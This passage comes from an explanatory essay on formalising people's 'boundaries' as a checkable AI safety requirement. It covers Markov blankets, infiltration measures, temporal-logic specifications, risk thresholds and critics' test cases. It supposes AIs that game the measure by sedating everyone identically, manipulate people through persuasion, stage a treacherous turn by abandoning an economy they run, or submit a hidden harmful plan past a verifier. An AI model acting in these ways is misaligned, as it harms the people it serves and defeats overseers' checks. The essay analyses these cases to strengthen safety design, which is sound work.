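Suppose the patient's inner state is a single bit, V, and her senses deliver another bit, P. Her next inner state is normally V xor P, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. But with probability q, something tampers with her and replaces the next inner bit with an environment bit, E, which is independent of the others and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The example leaves out A.

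Someone who knows V and P but not E will predict V xor P. They will be wrong with probability q/2, because half of the replaced bits match the prediction by luck. Their uncertainty is h(q/2), where h is binary entropy:

h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Someone who also knows E is certain of the outcome whenever E equals V xor P, which happens half the time. Otherwise the outcome depends on whether the tampering occurred, so their uncertainty is h(q). This averages to ½h(q), and therefore

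infiltration = h(q/2) − ½h(q)

The table compares this with the extra error of a model fixed beforehand, which gives V xor P a probability of 99 percent and allows a 1 percent deviation.

| Probability of tampering, q | Infiltration (bits) | Extra error of the fixed model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.33 |

The fixed model has a small error even without tampering, because it allows for deviations that never occur. This is one reason Dalrymple's definition refers to an increase in error. The last column also depends heavily on the 1 percent. A model that allowed no deviation would have infinite error the first time somebody tampered.

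Suppose the environment bit is always 1. At q = 1, the patient's inner state no longer depends on anything she perceives, yet infiltration is zero because a bit that never varies carries no information. The fixed model still has 3.33 bits of extra error, provided V xor P is 0 as often as it is 1. The hospital equivalent is a sedative drip that runs at the same rate in every history the world model considers. In a model refitted to those histories, sedation would be the patient's normal state. An AI that drugged everyone identically would therefore score well, which is a serious gap in a safety measure.

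One could close this gap by measuring the effect of an intervention. If a modeller flips the environment bit by hand, the patient's next inner bit changes with probability q, no matter how often the environment bit varies naturally. One could also use a fixed model, but that can raise false alarms. For example, if a good conversation lifts the patient out of a long depression, a model of her old habits may predict her behaviour badly even though nothing bypassed her senses.

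### People who move and exchange matter

The patient in the example never leaves her bed, so the example doesn't address movement. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, once argued in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* that movement makes Markov blankets unusable as boundaries. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

In a physical model where each variable describes one place at one time, a modeller can draw a blanket around a patient who lies still or moves at a known speed in a known direction, because she occupies a predictable set of variables. But if she turns left or right depending on what she hears, no fixed set of variables contains all of her and nothing else. Finding out which way she went doesn't help, since a blanket is a property of the model before anyone knows the values of its variables. A modeller could instead include a variable that represents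 the patient wherever she goes, but Demski argued that such a model already has a node labelled "you", so no blanket is needed to find her.

John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that Demski had considered only "structural" blankets, which are cuts through a fixed graph. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another. Skin temperature can be part of such a blanket, because a modeller can define it without knowing where the skin is. Wentworth still thought the simplest setup lacked some account of where the agent is. Demski rejected even that criticism and withdrew his argument. His post now carries a note that it wrongly assumed blankets have to "relate nicely to a causal model".

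Demski's follow-up, however, describes a problem with dropping this assumption. A blanket made of arbitrary variables may have no causal direction, which Critch needs to distinguish inputs from outputs. One commenter proposes restoring direction through causal abstraction. A high-level variable such as skin temperature could be a complicated function of the whole physical state, as long as changing it in the abstract model corresponds to some change in the physical one. Critch's formalism allows this because it already defines V, A, P and E as functions of the world's state. The remark about the node labelled "you" is also less of a problem for Dalrymple, because his plan has people help write the patient into the model and he needs the boundary mainly to test what happens to her.

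Living things also replace their own material. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that organisms continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, so they do not have stable Markov blankets. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, respond to this kind of criticism by letting the blanket change. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system as internal, boundary or environment. These labels can change over time, but an element must be labelled boundary before it can move between environment and internal. An oxygen molecule could be labelled environment in the room, boundary in the lining of the lung and internal in the blood.

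Finding blankets is computationally hard even if they don't move, because the number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of variables. Finding one also proves little, because every element has its own blanket. Beck and Ramstead therefore look for the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour.

They tested the algorithm on small simulations, including a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball knocks the ball at the far end of a row into the air. An algorithm with static blankets always picked out the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The dynamic algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on. In a simulation of a burning fuse, its best-scoring solutions followed the flame, but some runs labelled the burned portion as the object.

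The last test was a simulated cell that assembles itself out of loose particles. The algorithm found five objects, including a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. But the complex membrane was a later stage of the simple one, and the tight nucleus was a later stage of the disordered one. Treating stages as separate objects is reasonable if the aim is a compact description, and Beck and Ramstead claim no deeper significance for the labels. It would be a defect in a safety requirement, because a patient who falls asleep must still count as the same object. Beck and Ramstead also class two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike, even if their insides are completely different, but a requirement about people has to protect what is inside.

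### One clock for the whole world

Critch's formalism uses a single clock that moves the entire world forward in discrete steps. Dalrymple calls this "clearly inadequate" in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*.

One difficulty is that whether something counts as infiltration depends on the length of a time step. If a step lasts an hour, the chatbot can explain the operation and change the patient's mind within a single step. What she was hearing at the start of the hour doesn't include the conversation, so the chatbot's state helps predict her later thoughts, and this counts as infiltration. Millisecond steps avoid this, but they are also short enough for a surgeon's blade to register in the skin before it reaches anything deeper. No single step length is likely to suit nerves, conversations and slow poisons equally well.

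Dalrymple would replace the clock with a partial order of causal precedence, which records only which events causally precede which others. The patient's heartbeat and a delivery at the back door might then have no order relative to each other. He thinks this may be enough for his purposes. Garrabrant wants to define boundaries without relying on time, and he draws on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Dalrymple considers Garrabrant's view of time better still and wouldn't be shocked if it proved necessary, but he expects defining boundaries that way to be even harder.

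### The 2024 workshops

Many of the people involved met in February 2024 at the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop to explore what one might want from boundaries. Lakin lists thirteen participants, including Dalrymple, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski and Beck. The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in Berkeley in April, with many category theorists, who study mathematical structures by how they connect and combine. It aimed to develop the mathematics far enough for eventual use in real situations.

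The April group spent much of its time on more basic matters. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), by one of the participants, describes a small group's discussion after a talk by Nathaniel Virgo on the good regulator theorem, a result in control theory about when a controller must contain a model of what it controls. The group wrote down Virgo's key words and symbols and discovered that each member was translating them into a different mathematical language. The members, who had come to negotiate the meaning of "boundary" and "boundary violation", found themselves discussing what "system" and "dynamics" meant.

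The group then proposed definitions from a branch of category theory. An interface is a type, a system is an object with a given interface, and an interaction is a rule for combining several interfaces into one. These definitions give a precise meaning to joining a patient, a nurse and a drip into a larger system. The group had not yet defined when one of them has violated another's boundary, or what "state space", "time" and "part of the system" mean. Other participants wrote about control theory and nondeterministic systems.

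Manifund, a funding platform, lists three follow-up grants totaling about $10,000, made from money left over after the workshop. One went to Thomas Cederborg for work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries, and another paid for a participant's travel to a conference.

### The same boundary at different scales

The organisers of the April workshop also wanted a way to recognise the same violation in different scientific models. A world model for the hospital might combine models of how drugs act on cells, the patient's physiology and who is in which room. If the requirement refers to the patient's boundary in one of these models, verification requires identifying what that boundary corresponds to in the others.

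Low infiltration in one model doesn't guarantee low infiltration in another unless someone has proved how the models relate. Leaving detail out of E can only lower the measured infiltration, but leaving detail out of V, A or P can raise it. In the single-bit example without tampering, suppose that P is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the environment contains a copy of it, as when the patient hears a doctor who is still speaking. Infiltration is zero. If a coarser model omits P, the copy in the environment becomes the only way to predict the patient's next state, and infiltration rises to a full bit. The same error would occur in a model that records that the doctor spoke but not what she said.

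Dalrymple hopes boundaries could make it easier to model the world at several scales. Engineers already simulate a moving fluid by dividing it into cells and tracking the net flow across each cell's boundary. He suggests it may be worth building a general concept of boundaries into an AI system's most basic categories, so that the system is more likely to represent people as distinct entities.

### Finding people in the model

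If nobody has labelled the people in the data, a program has to find them. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests causal discovery, which infers what causes what from observations or experiments. There is little evidence that this would work on real people. The post reports that a researcher in the field said it might be possible.

*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) presents a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data. It groups variables that carry information about one another and tests whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket, allowing a small leak of information. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts the variables of each group into inputs, outputs and internal states.

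Zarncke tested the program on simulated agents, simple machines in a shared environment, and it had trouble even with these. It quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also counted agents that behaved identically as one, as it would a row of identical solar panels. It tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke altered the simulated machines to avoid rare changes. Interaction and rare changes both matter in a hospital, where a nurse and a patient respond to each other all day and the rare changes are often emergencies. The program also needs data from inside each agent, which is hard to get for people. Zarncke acknowledges that the method can't yet find agents in real-world data, though he points out that people learn to do this fairly well.

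Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, gives each point in space a number between 0 and 1 for how independent the inside and the outside are, given a local blanket. Because this is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no test, it suits boundaries that leak. However, it describes boundaries as features of space, and Dalrymple's boundaries are not.

If people help choose the model's concepts, as Dalrymple intends, they won't have to find the patient in raw data, but they will still have to decide which variables belong to her, her senses or the room. A pacemaker is hard to assign because it sits inside her chest, but a doctor can reprogram it from across the room.

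## How the definition would become a requirement a verifier can check

Suppose the modellers have agreed which variables belong to the patient and can measure how badly each step of a plan breaches her boundary, using either infiltration or prediction error. A verifier needs a yes-or-no question, so somebody still has to decide how large a breach matters, how long the policy must avoid one, how small the chance of failure must be, whose boundaries count, how to combine the results for different people, and what to compare them with.

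### The requirement as a formula

Computer scientists write requirements of this sort in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time and how likely it is. A boundary requirement could look like this:

P≤δ [ F≤T ( vᵢ > θ for some i in H ) ]

In words, the probability that any protected person's violation measure exceeds θ within T steps is at most δ. H is the set of protected people, and vᵢ is the measure for person i. F, for "finally", means that the event in round brackets happens at some point, and the T attached to it sets the deadline. P≤δ means that the probability of the event in square brackets is at most δ. The baseline has no symbol because the modellers use it to compute v.

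Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a version called probabilistic computation tree logic, and Dalrymple's own comments mention a close relative, pLTL. Either can express this formula. The formula has to hold for every probability distribution the world model allows. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), it also has to hold for every plausible initial condition. In the hospital, those conditions include a night when half the nurses are ill.

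Designing a specification language that can cover people, drugs and buildings at once is still a research problem. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work on specification languages led by Pawel Sobocinski at Tallinn University of Technology. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V2* still includes the question of how to widen the range of systems for which people can express safety requirements.

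### How large a breach matters

A threshold of zero would fail every policy, since skin lets heat through and a model of the patient that is fixed in advance makes some errors even when nobody tampers with her. A generous threshold can let real violations through if the modellers compare it with infiltration averaged over everything that might happen. In the earlier single-bit example, an outside bit replaces the patient's next inner state one time in ten, but the average infiltration is only 0.052 bits, so a threshold of 0.1 bits would pass a policy that did this.

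The formula avoids this if v has a value for each step of a single trajectory. One candidate for v uses two models, one with arrows across the boundary and one without, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Its average over all outcomes is the extra prediction error. With the fixed model from the example, v is about 3.3 bits whenever the tampering changes the patient's inner state, which happens on 5 percent of steps. A policy that tampers this often has a 99.4 percent chance of exceeding a threshold of 1 bit within 100 steps, so the verifier would reject it.

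A slow enough sedative could stay below the threshold at every step and still leave the patient unconscious by evening. The modellers could prevent this by summing v over, say, the past day, but then they also have to choose the length of that window.

### Time horizons and trajectories

The acceptable probability of failure means little without a time horizon. Dalrymple has given one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable risk threshold, which is a probability of about 0.00002 for a policy that runs for a week and about 0.03 for one that runs for thirty years.

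The period over which the verifier checks consequences can also differ from the period in which the AI acts. Dalrymple explained in the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems* that the score of a system with his shutdown timer doesn't count anything that happens after the timer runs out. The system therefore gains nothing by persuading people to keep it running, but it also loses nothing if a drug it gave on the last day damages the patient's liver a month later. A verifier could catch such harm by checking the formula over a longer period than the AI's own, but the world model would then have to predict the patient's health further ahead.

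Within that period, the formula applies to the whole trajectory. Dalrymple's reason is that if the score depended only on world states, the ends could always justify the means. Two trajectories can end with the same healed patient and the same signed consent form, even if in one of them she signed only after the operation. A temporal logic formula can distinguish them with the operator "until", as in "no incision until the patient has consented". Trajectories also include the AI's actions, so a requirement can forbid the AI from lying to her even if she never believes the lie.

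### Who counts, and how to combine them

Davidad would extend some protection to animals, plants and institutions, but the formula doesn't allow degrees of protection, since a mouse in the hospital's laboratory either belongs to H or doesn't. Giving mice weaker protection would require a second formula with its own threshold and probability limit. H must also be defined by a rule that identifies the protected people in any state of the model, because a list of names fixed at the start of a thirty-year policy would leave out everyone born later.

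Dalrymple suggested early on combining people's scores by taking the "minimum over all citizens". His scores run from zero downward, so the minimum is the score of whoever fares worst. The words "for some i in H" have the same role in the formula. In a large enough population, one patient's violation would barely affect an average.

Taking a minimum over boundary violations has an advantage over bargaining between people's preferences. Dalrymple's bargaining procedure considers only changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* imagined two men, Gregg and Jeff, who both believe that any AI must punish heretics but disagree about who the heretics are. If everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, any improvement in anyone's life makes Gregg or Jeff worse off by his own standards, so two such people among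 billions are enough to rule out every improvement. The minimum over boundary violations avoids this problem because a heretic's good fortune doesn't bypass Gregg's senses or enter his body. This assumes that Gregg's outrage isn't an injury, which most people would accept, though Gregg would not.

### Compared with what?

Some patients will be harmed whatever the AI does. If nurses already give one patient in a thousand the wrong drug, every policy, including doing nothing, would exceed a limit of one in ten thousand on all violations.

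Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition of harm that includes a baseline. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model also contains a default utility as the baseline, roughly what one would normally expect in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. For example, say a drug leaves a patient at 0.6 and another drug would have left her at 0.8. The choice of drug harmed her if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. They consider this definition only a starting point and call its use in a complex world model "a challenge".

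Dalrymple's earlier example uses a different baseline. It sets a limit of one in ten thousand on the probability of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing, so a verifier has to follow individuals instead of comparing rates. Suppose the AI takes over the drug round and the error rate stays at one in a thousand, but the errors now affect different patients. Comparing rates would show no harm, but following individuals would show that nearly every patient who got the wrong drug would have been fine without the AI.

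Following individuals stops working over long periods, although it seems fairer than comparing death rates. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, and which people die depends on split-second timing. Almost anything an AI does will eventually shift that timing. After a few years, most of those who die on the roads will be people who would have survived if the AI had done nothing, even if the total is the same. Comparing rates avoids this absurd result, but it would also allow an AI to kill one person for each life it saved.

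### The 2023 design rules

The formula determines whether a policy passes. Many policies may pass, and some could respect everyone's boundaries while taking control of much else. Dalrymple's rules in *A list of core AI safety problems* are about the score that guides the search for a policy.

The score should have both an upper and a lower limit, or just record whether a catastrophe occurred. The upper limit lets a policy satisfy the requirement completely, and the lower limit keeps a one-in-a-billion scenario with an enormous penalty from dominating an average. The features in his 2022 hypothesis had only an upper limit.

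The score should also stop rising at a reasonable probability of success. Dalrymple's cap of 98 percent corresponds to a δ of 0.02. A policy with an average rate of one catastrophe per millennium would reach that 2 percent probability of failure in about twenty years.

The remaining two rules, a penalty for divergence from the status quo and Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour, depend on each other. Suppose the world model predicts with 95 percent probability that the patient will choose tea over coffee, and tea is taken as the status quo. An AI that removes the coffee makes the forecast certain to come true, so the penalty favours interference. If the model allows either choice without assigning probabilities, the verifier has to compare what happens with and without the AI for each possible patient. Removing the coffee changes nothing for a tea drinker but a lot for a coffee drinker,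 whereas leaving the drinks alone changes nothing for either. Leaving them alone therefore has the lower worst-case penalty.

A single probability can't always describe an outcome that depends on someone's choice. Davidad gives the example of a coin that lands heads exactly when someone bets on tails. Whatever probability is assigned to heads, at least one of the two bets seems to break even or better on average, although both always lose. People can be like this coin because what they do may depend on what the AI does.

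### What counts as divergence

Wei Dai's question about divergence came from a worry about propaganda. In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, he described a catastrophe in which AI-generated persuasion leaves everyone "effectively insane". He doubted that a checker could recognise misleading arguments without a specification of human values or a solution to deep philosophical problems.

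Dalrymple replied that the superintelligent part of the system would only supply a proof that a policy meets the specification in the world model, and would never present moral arguments. People would debate moral questions earlier, while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants no smarter than humans. The penalty and the Knightian uncertainty would steer the search away from policies that spread propaganda.

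He conceded that someone could misuse the design by replacing the vague description of people with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The resulting policy might try to persuade people after all. His safety case therefore depends partly on the system lacking a detailed model of how people react, which will be hard to maintain for an AI whose job includes caring for patients.

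Dai then asked how to define divergence so that it allows ordinary butterfly effects but still forbids propaganda. Another reader replied that propaganda might be unnecessary, because Dalrymple's plan already requires governments to agree to follow it. The reader also thought a time limit would make the plan less likely to change people's values as a side effect. These points give the AI less reason to manipulate people, but they don't define divergence.

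Knightian uncertainty makes this problem worse in one respect. If people in the model can respond to anything in any way, the sight of a robot on a roof might lead a passer-by to abandon her career. The worst case then includes enormous divergence for almost any visible action, so the safest policy is to do nothing. Dalrymple thinks this kind of paralysis is the most likely way his approach would fail. He still thinks people could specify some ambitious tasks without causing it, such as having robots install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and talk to people only through a highly structured script.

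In the same comment, he gives something close to a definition, which he calls a FEEF ("free energy of the expected future") objective. The modeller starts with the forecast for a world without the AI and keeps only the futures in which the AI's goal is met anyway. The AI should then make the actual distribution of outcomes as close as possible to this filtered forecast. Suppose the goal is to shorten the hospital's waiting list, and the filtered forecast leaves ten unrelated yes-or-no matters as coin tosses. An AI that leaves them alone adds no divergence, while one that determines all ten selects one possibility out of 1,024, which adds 10 bits if the modeller uses Kullback–Leibler divergence.

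This method tolerates many butterfly effects. If the AI's work changes who catches which bus, a different future occurs, but the probability of each kind of future hardly changes. The method works less well for goals that people would almost never reach without the AI. If the only realistic way for the waiting list to disappear by Friday without the AI is for most of the patients to die, the filtered forecast consists mainly of futures in which they die, and a policy that produced a similar future would score well. The boundary requirement would have to rule out such policies separately.

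### A worked example

The formula can be applied to a single patient. At each step, a policy violates her boundary with a probability p between 0.00005 and 0.0002. The horizon is 100 steps, and δ is 0.01. If p is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Probability of a violation per step | Probability within 100 steps | At most 0.01? |
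|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00499 | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 0.00995 | Yes |
| 0.0002 | 0.0198 | No |

A modeller who settles on 0.0001 as the best estimate will narrowly approve the policy, but a verifier that has to cover the whole range must reject it. A modeller who uses ordinary probabilities could also reject it, since weighting the two ends of the range equally gives 0.0124.

The developers could gather evidence that p is never much above 0.0001. They could also shorten the horizon to 50 steps, which brings the worst case down to 0.00995. But if they renew the policy for another 50 steps with a second proof, the patient faces the original worst-case risk of 0.0198, even though both proofs are valid. A probability limit needs to apply to a period that renewals can't reset.

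Errors in the world model add to the risk. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model over n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people should then believe the policy will satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001, 100 steps can add almost 0.01 to the risk, so the policy that narrowly passed could have a total risk of nearly 0.02.

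If H includes all 8 billion people on Earth, the average risk per person has to be about 1.25 in a trillion to hold the expected number of violations to 0.01 over the whole period. The probability that anyone suffers a violation is then also at most 0.01, even if the risks to different people are related. No trial could measure a risk this small. A proof would have to show that, for nearly everyone, nothing the policy does can breach their boundary within the horizon. That may be possible for a hospital system that controls nothing outside the building, but it is much harder for a system that alters the climate.

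A policy can satisfy the formula without keeping the expected number of violations low, as a comparison of three policies shows.

| Policy | Probability that anyone suffers a violation | Expected number of violations | Highest risk to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone independently faces a risk of 1.25 in a trillion | 0.00995 | 0.01 | 1.25 in a trillion |
| Everyone suffers a violation together, with probability 0.01 | 0.01 | 80 million | 0.01 |
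| One person certainly suffers a violation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With δ at 0.01, the formula accepts a 1 percent chance of violating everyone's boundaries but rejects the certain violation of one person's. The minimum over all citizens has the same flaw, since it depends only on how badly the worst-off person fares and not on how many others fare equally badly.

Safety engineers handle this with what Dalrymple and colleagues call a societal risk curve, which relates the size of an accident to how often it may happen per year. A specification could similarly combine several formulas. It might allow a 1 percent chance that anyone suffers a violation, a one-in-a-million chance that more than a thousand people do, and a far smaller chance that a billion do.

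### Technical choices and moral ones

Mathematicians and engineers can settle some of these matters without discussing ethics. They can define v for a single trajectory, convert a yearly risk into a limit for a given horizon, and calculate the worst case across a range of probabilities. More data could narrow that range. The baseline is partly technical, since predicting what would have happened without the AI is a scientific problem, but deciding whether that is the right comparison is a moral judgement. For example, if the baseline is the AI doing nothing, an AI that lets a man drown when it could easily have saved him counts as having harmed nobody.

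No measurement can determine whether a mouse belongs in H, how much interference with someone's mind is tolerable, whether one catastrophe per millennium is rare enough, or whether an AI may endanger one person to protect a thousand. Writing the requirement still involves answering some questions about human values, although proponents hoped that boundaries would let people avoid specifying those values.

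These questions are still much narrower than what makes a good life, and regulators already answer similar ones for dams and medicines. Writing the answers as a few numbers would at least let outsiders challenge them. But regulators can tighten a limit after an accident, and they could not do that after human extinction.

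## Objections that the requirement protects too little or forbids too much

Even if people agreed on every number in the formula, the requirement could still cover the wrong things. Critics have described ways to ruin or end someone's life without violating their boundary, as well as boundary violations that almost everyone would want to allow.

### Seven test cases

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked about seven cases, and Dalrymple gave a verdict on each.

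| What the AI does | Does it violate the person's boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracts them by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroys all their food sources without touching them | Almost surely not |
| Keeps a cure to itself while they are dying | Definitely not |
| Encases their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
| Gives them food they would have bought anyway | Probably not |
| Offers a bad trade that someone else's ad has primed them to accept | Definitely not |
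| Shows them the ad itself | Maybe |

An AI that respected only boundaries could starve everyone. Dalrymple replies that this is why the requirement also needs a handful of constructive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. These goals would close the gap, but an AI can satisfy a prohibition by doing nothing, whereas a goal that people have food may fail because of a drought.

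His verdicts on concrete and food are also hard to reconcile. He counts the concrete as a violation because the usual model of a person includes the ability to walk to a nearby street. But a typical person can also find something to eat, and a model that included this ability would be just as wrong once the food was gone. Whether something counts as a violation seems to depend on which ordinary abilities the modellers include.

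Another reply in the discussion is that boundaries might extend to property, but a commenter pointed out that most people's food sources belong to a farmer. Burning the fields would then violate the farmer's boundary, but buying them and leaving them fallow would violate nobody's. D'Alessandro mentions a similar possibility, in which an AI lawfully acquires much of what civilisation depends on and refuses to sell it at prices people can afford.

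Dalrymple reasons that failing to provide the cure has no counterfactual impact, since the person would have died without the AI too. A reader asked whether this still holds if the disease is about to violate the person's boundary and the cure would prevent it. It does if the requirement counts only the effects of the AI's own actions. But then the requirement would not protect against a natural pandemic, although Dalrymple hoped boundary preservation would work against pandemics. To protect against natural pandemics, it would have to count violations whatever their cause.

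### Persuasion

Dalrymple is least sure about the ad. If the ad affects people's decisions in the way a model of typical human interaction predicts, it uses a normal channel and violates nothing. An unprecedented superstimulus, far more compelling than what people normally encounter, would be a violation. But he thinks ordinary advertising is already pretty bad, and he calls this "a weak point" of the concept.

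The boundary requirement is weakest against persuasion, and this gap may be large, because Dalrymple's own estimates imply that persuasion is more dangerous than control of robots and factories. In *Dialogue*, Alfour asked him about language-model agents that could talk nine out of ten people into almost anything within five minutes. Dalrymple guessed that such agents would have a 20 to 60 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly enough power to overrule everyone else. For agents with robots and factories that could build more robots, he guessed 5 to 15 percent.

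He suggests two additions. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. Confined AI supervisors of about human ability would examine each proposed action, and the system would reject any action they could interpret as a meaningful message. This rule is easy to understand, but the hospital's chatbot could no longer explain the operation, so a nurse would have to do it. The supervisors might also miss messages that are too subtle.

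His other suggestion is to use a criterion for deception proposed by the writer Mariven. The verifier would then need to model people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which Dalrymple says is not entirely accurate scientifically. Even a perfect test for deception might not be enough. D'Alessandro points out that a superhumanly persuasive AI could presumably convince people without deceiving them, and that nobody has a clear rule for how much pressure turns persuasion into manipulation. Dalrymple asked for more work and proposals.

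Wei Dai raises a more general objection in the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*. He doubts that a checker could recognise misleading arguments without a theory of values. If he is right, a ban on mass manipulation would be as hard to specify as values themselves.

Dalrymple's answer is that the superintelligence returns only a checked plan and never argues about values. This deals well with the danger that the AI talks its overseers into approving a bad plan, but a verifier still couldn't use it to identify plans that would manipulate the public. For that, Dalrymple relies on the penalty for divergence and on Knightian uncertainty about people, and both have problems.

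The requirement also does not stop someone else from building a propaganda machine. Dalrymple treats this as misuse, which he would handle through international control of computing hardware. He adds that people have to deal with misuse sooner than accidents, because catastrophic misuse becomes possible at a lower level of technology.

### An AI that stops helping

Roman Leventov, in a comment on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, imagines an AI that automates the whole economy and waits until people can no longer run it themselves. The AI then stops maintaining the machines and watches humanity die out. He says this would respect everyone's boundaries and still be an "evil treacherous turn".

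Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, because someone who makes a promise gives the other person a piece of themselves to plan around, and going back on it takes something from that person. This would cover an AI that made an agreement, provided the modellers could define a promise. It would not cover an AI that sold cheaper bread until the last bakery closed, because that AI hadn't promised anything.

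The same disaster could happen without malice. Under Dalrymple's timer, a policy might run the farms well for thirty years and then shut down on schedule, and nothing that happened afterwards would count towards its score. A verifier with a longer time horizon could predict the famine, but because starvation isn't a boundary violation, only the clause about food would give it grounds to reject the policy.

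Here too, whether the shutdown counts as a harm depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the day the AI shuts down, stopping looks like an omission, much like withholding a cure. But the shutdown is clearly a harm compared with a world in which the AI never took over the farms and people kept growing their own food.

### Hurting Steve through someone else

Thomas Cederborg describes a way to hurt someone without affecting anything inside his boundary. Bob wants to hurt Steve, whom he knew before the AI existed. The AI uses Bob's memories to work out what kinds of minds Steve would care about, then creates them and makes them suffer. Steve never finds out. The AI needs no information from inside Steve's boundary, and its predictions of what he will do and experience don't change.

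The obvious reply is to add the new minds to the set of protected people. The AI then couldn't torment them without violating their boundaries, just as it can't kill Steve's family without violating theirs. But the modellers would need a rule for which artificial minds to include.

Cederborg accepts that people can patch this hole. His main argument is that patching won't protect Steve from a clever AI that already wants to hurt him, because it can think of attacks that no human can. He compares this to keeping an AI in a box by blocking every escape route people can find. Even if they knew they had found every route a human could, Steve would have little reason to feel safe.

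A proof is stronger than a list of patches in one respect. If the verifier proves that a policy won't violate Steve's boundary, the proof covers every method the world model allows, including methods nobody has thought of. A clever AI gains nothing from inventing a new kind of violation, as long as the world model is right. It can still look for harms that the definition doesn't count as violations, and there Cederborg's argument still applies.­

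He limits the argument to an AI that already wants to hurt Steve, and says boundaries might still be useful against other dangers. He worries mainly about a future AI that carries out humanity's combined wishes, because a few fanatics might gain enough influence over it to have heretics punished. He would rather give each person meaningful influence over the preferences such an AI adopts about them, so that it never wants to hurt them.

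Dalrymple's design treats the system that searches for plans as untrusted, so it allows for the possibility that the system wants to hurt someone. If a thousand plans pass the check, a hostile system could submit the one that hurts Steve most. Dalrymple would limit the complexity of plans, which leaves less room for hidden purposes. His later idea of accepting only problems with a single correct answer goes further. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he gives the example of designing a mask. The specification would set the cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design was left. That could work for a mask, but it is hard to imagine tiebreakers that would single out one plan for protecting the world.

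### Surgery, cancer and consent

The requirement can also forbid too much. Dalrymple said early on that people probably couldn't use the Open Agency Architecture to prevent deaths from cancer. Cancer takes place inside the patient's Markov blanket, so treating it would conflict with boundary preservation, even though the tumour itself doesn't count as a violation.

This is tolerable if the requirement applies only to one AI system and human surgeons can still operate, but much worse if an AI enforces it on everyone. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple worries about an "overzealous boundary-protector" that stops the surgeon's blade even though the patient has consented.

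He hopes that boundary protocols would let people open their boundaries by agreement, as Critch's paramecia do. He couldn't formalise the protocols himself, and before the 2024 workshops he said he was keen to find out whether Critch could.

The temporal formula "no incision until the patient has consented" would put the events in the right order, but it leaves consent undefined. If the patient agrees to lose her left kidney, the surgeon may not take the right one. She may also change her mind before surgery, or arrive unconscious and unable to consent. Lakin adds that consent doesn't always cancel a violation. A commenter on his exchange with Dalrymple asks about euthanasia, where the patient agrees to end the life that her boundary is supposed to protect.

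Consent also makes the problem of persuasion more serious. If a patient's agreement makes an operation acceptable, an AI trying to get the operation done has a reason to talk her into it, and talking doesn't violate her boundary. A consent rule is therefore only as good as the rule against manipulation. The ban on superhuman systems talking to people would help, but the hospital would then need a person to ask for consent, and would have to make sure the AI didn't write what that person says to the patient.

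### Influences that reach everyone

Everyone affects other people's bodies all the time. The commenter who asked about euthanasia also asked whether the carbon dioxide in one person's breath violates another person's boundary. Dalrymple's prediction-error definition probably allows this because people normally live with each other's breath. He sees no fundamental difference between sound and physical contact, since the test for both is whether the influence is part of the usual flow through the senses.

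A threshold would permit small effects, but small effects add up. Another commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* imagines an AI that releases a little toxic gas, a billion of which would together make the planet uninhabitable. Suppose a gas becomes dangerous at 1,000 parts per million and the verifier lets each system add 1 part per million. Every system would pass, but a thousand of them would bring the air to the dangerous level.

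A limit on the total would be better, and Dalrymple's clause about the atmosphere could provide one. But whether one system's emissions are safe would then depend on how much the others emit. If the world model allowed the others to emit any amount, no system could pass, so people would have to divide the total into allowances and enforce them.

A reply in the same discussion warns that letting people decide where their own boundaries are instead would make it too easy to "get mugged", since anyone could declare an ordinary activity off limits and demand a concession. The writer thinks that people should usually learn to ignore distractions, but that society is right to blame someone who blows an airhorn in another person's ear. This is sensible, but it relies on the kind of social convention that Critch wanted to keep separate from boundaries.

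### Aggressors and the night watchman

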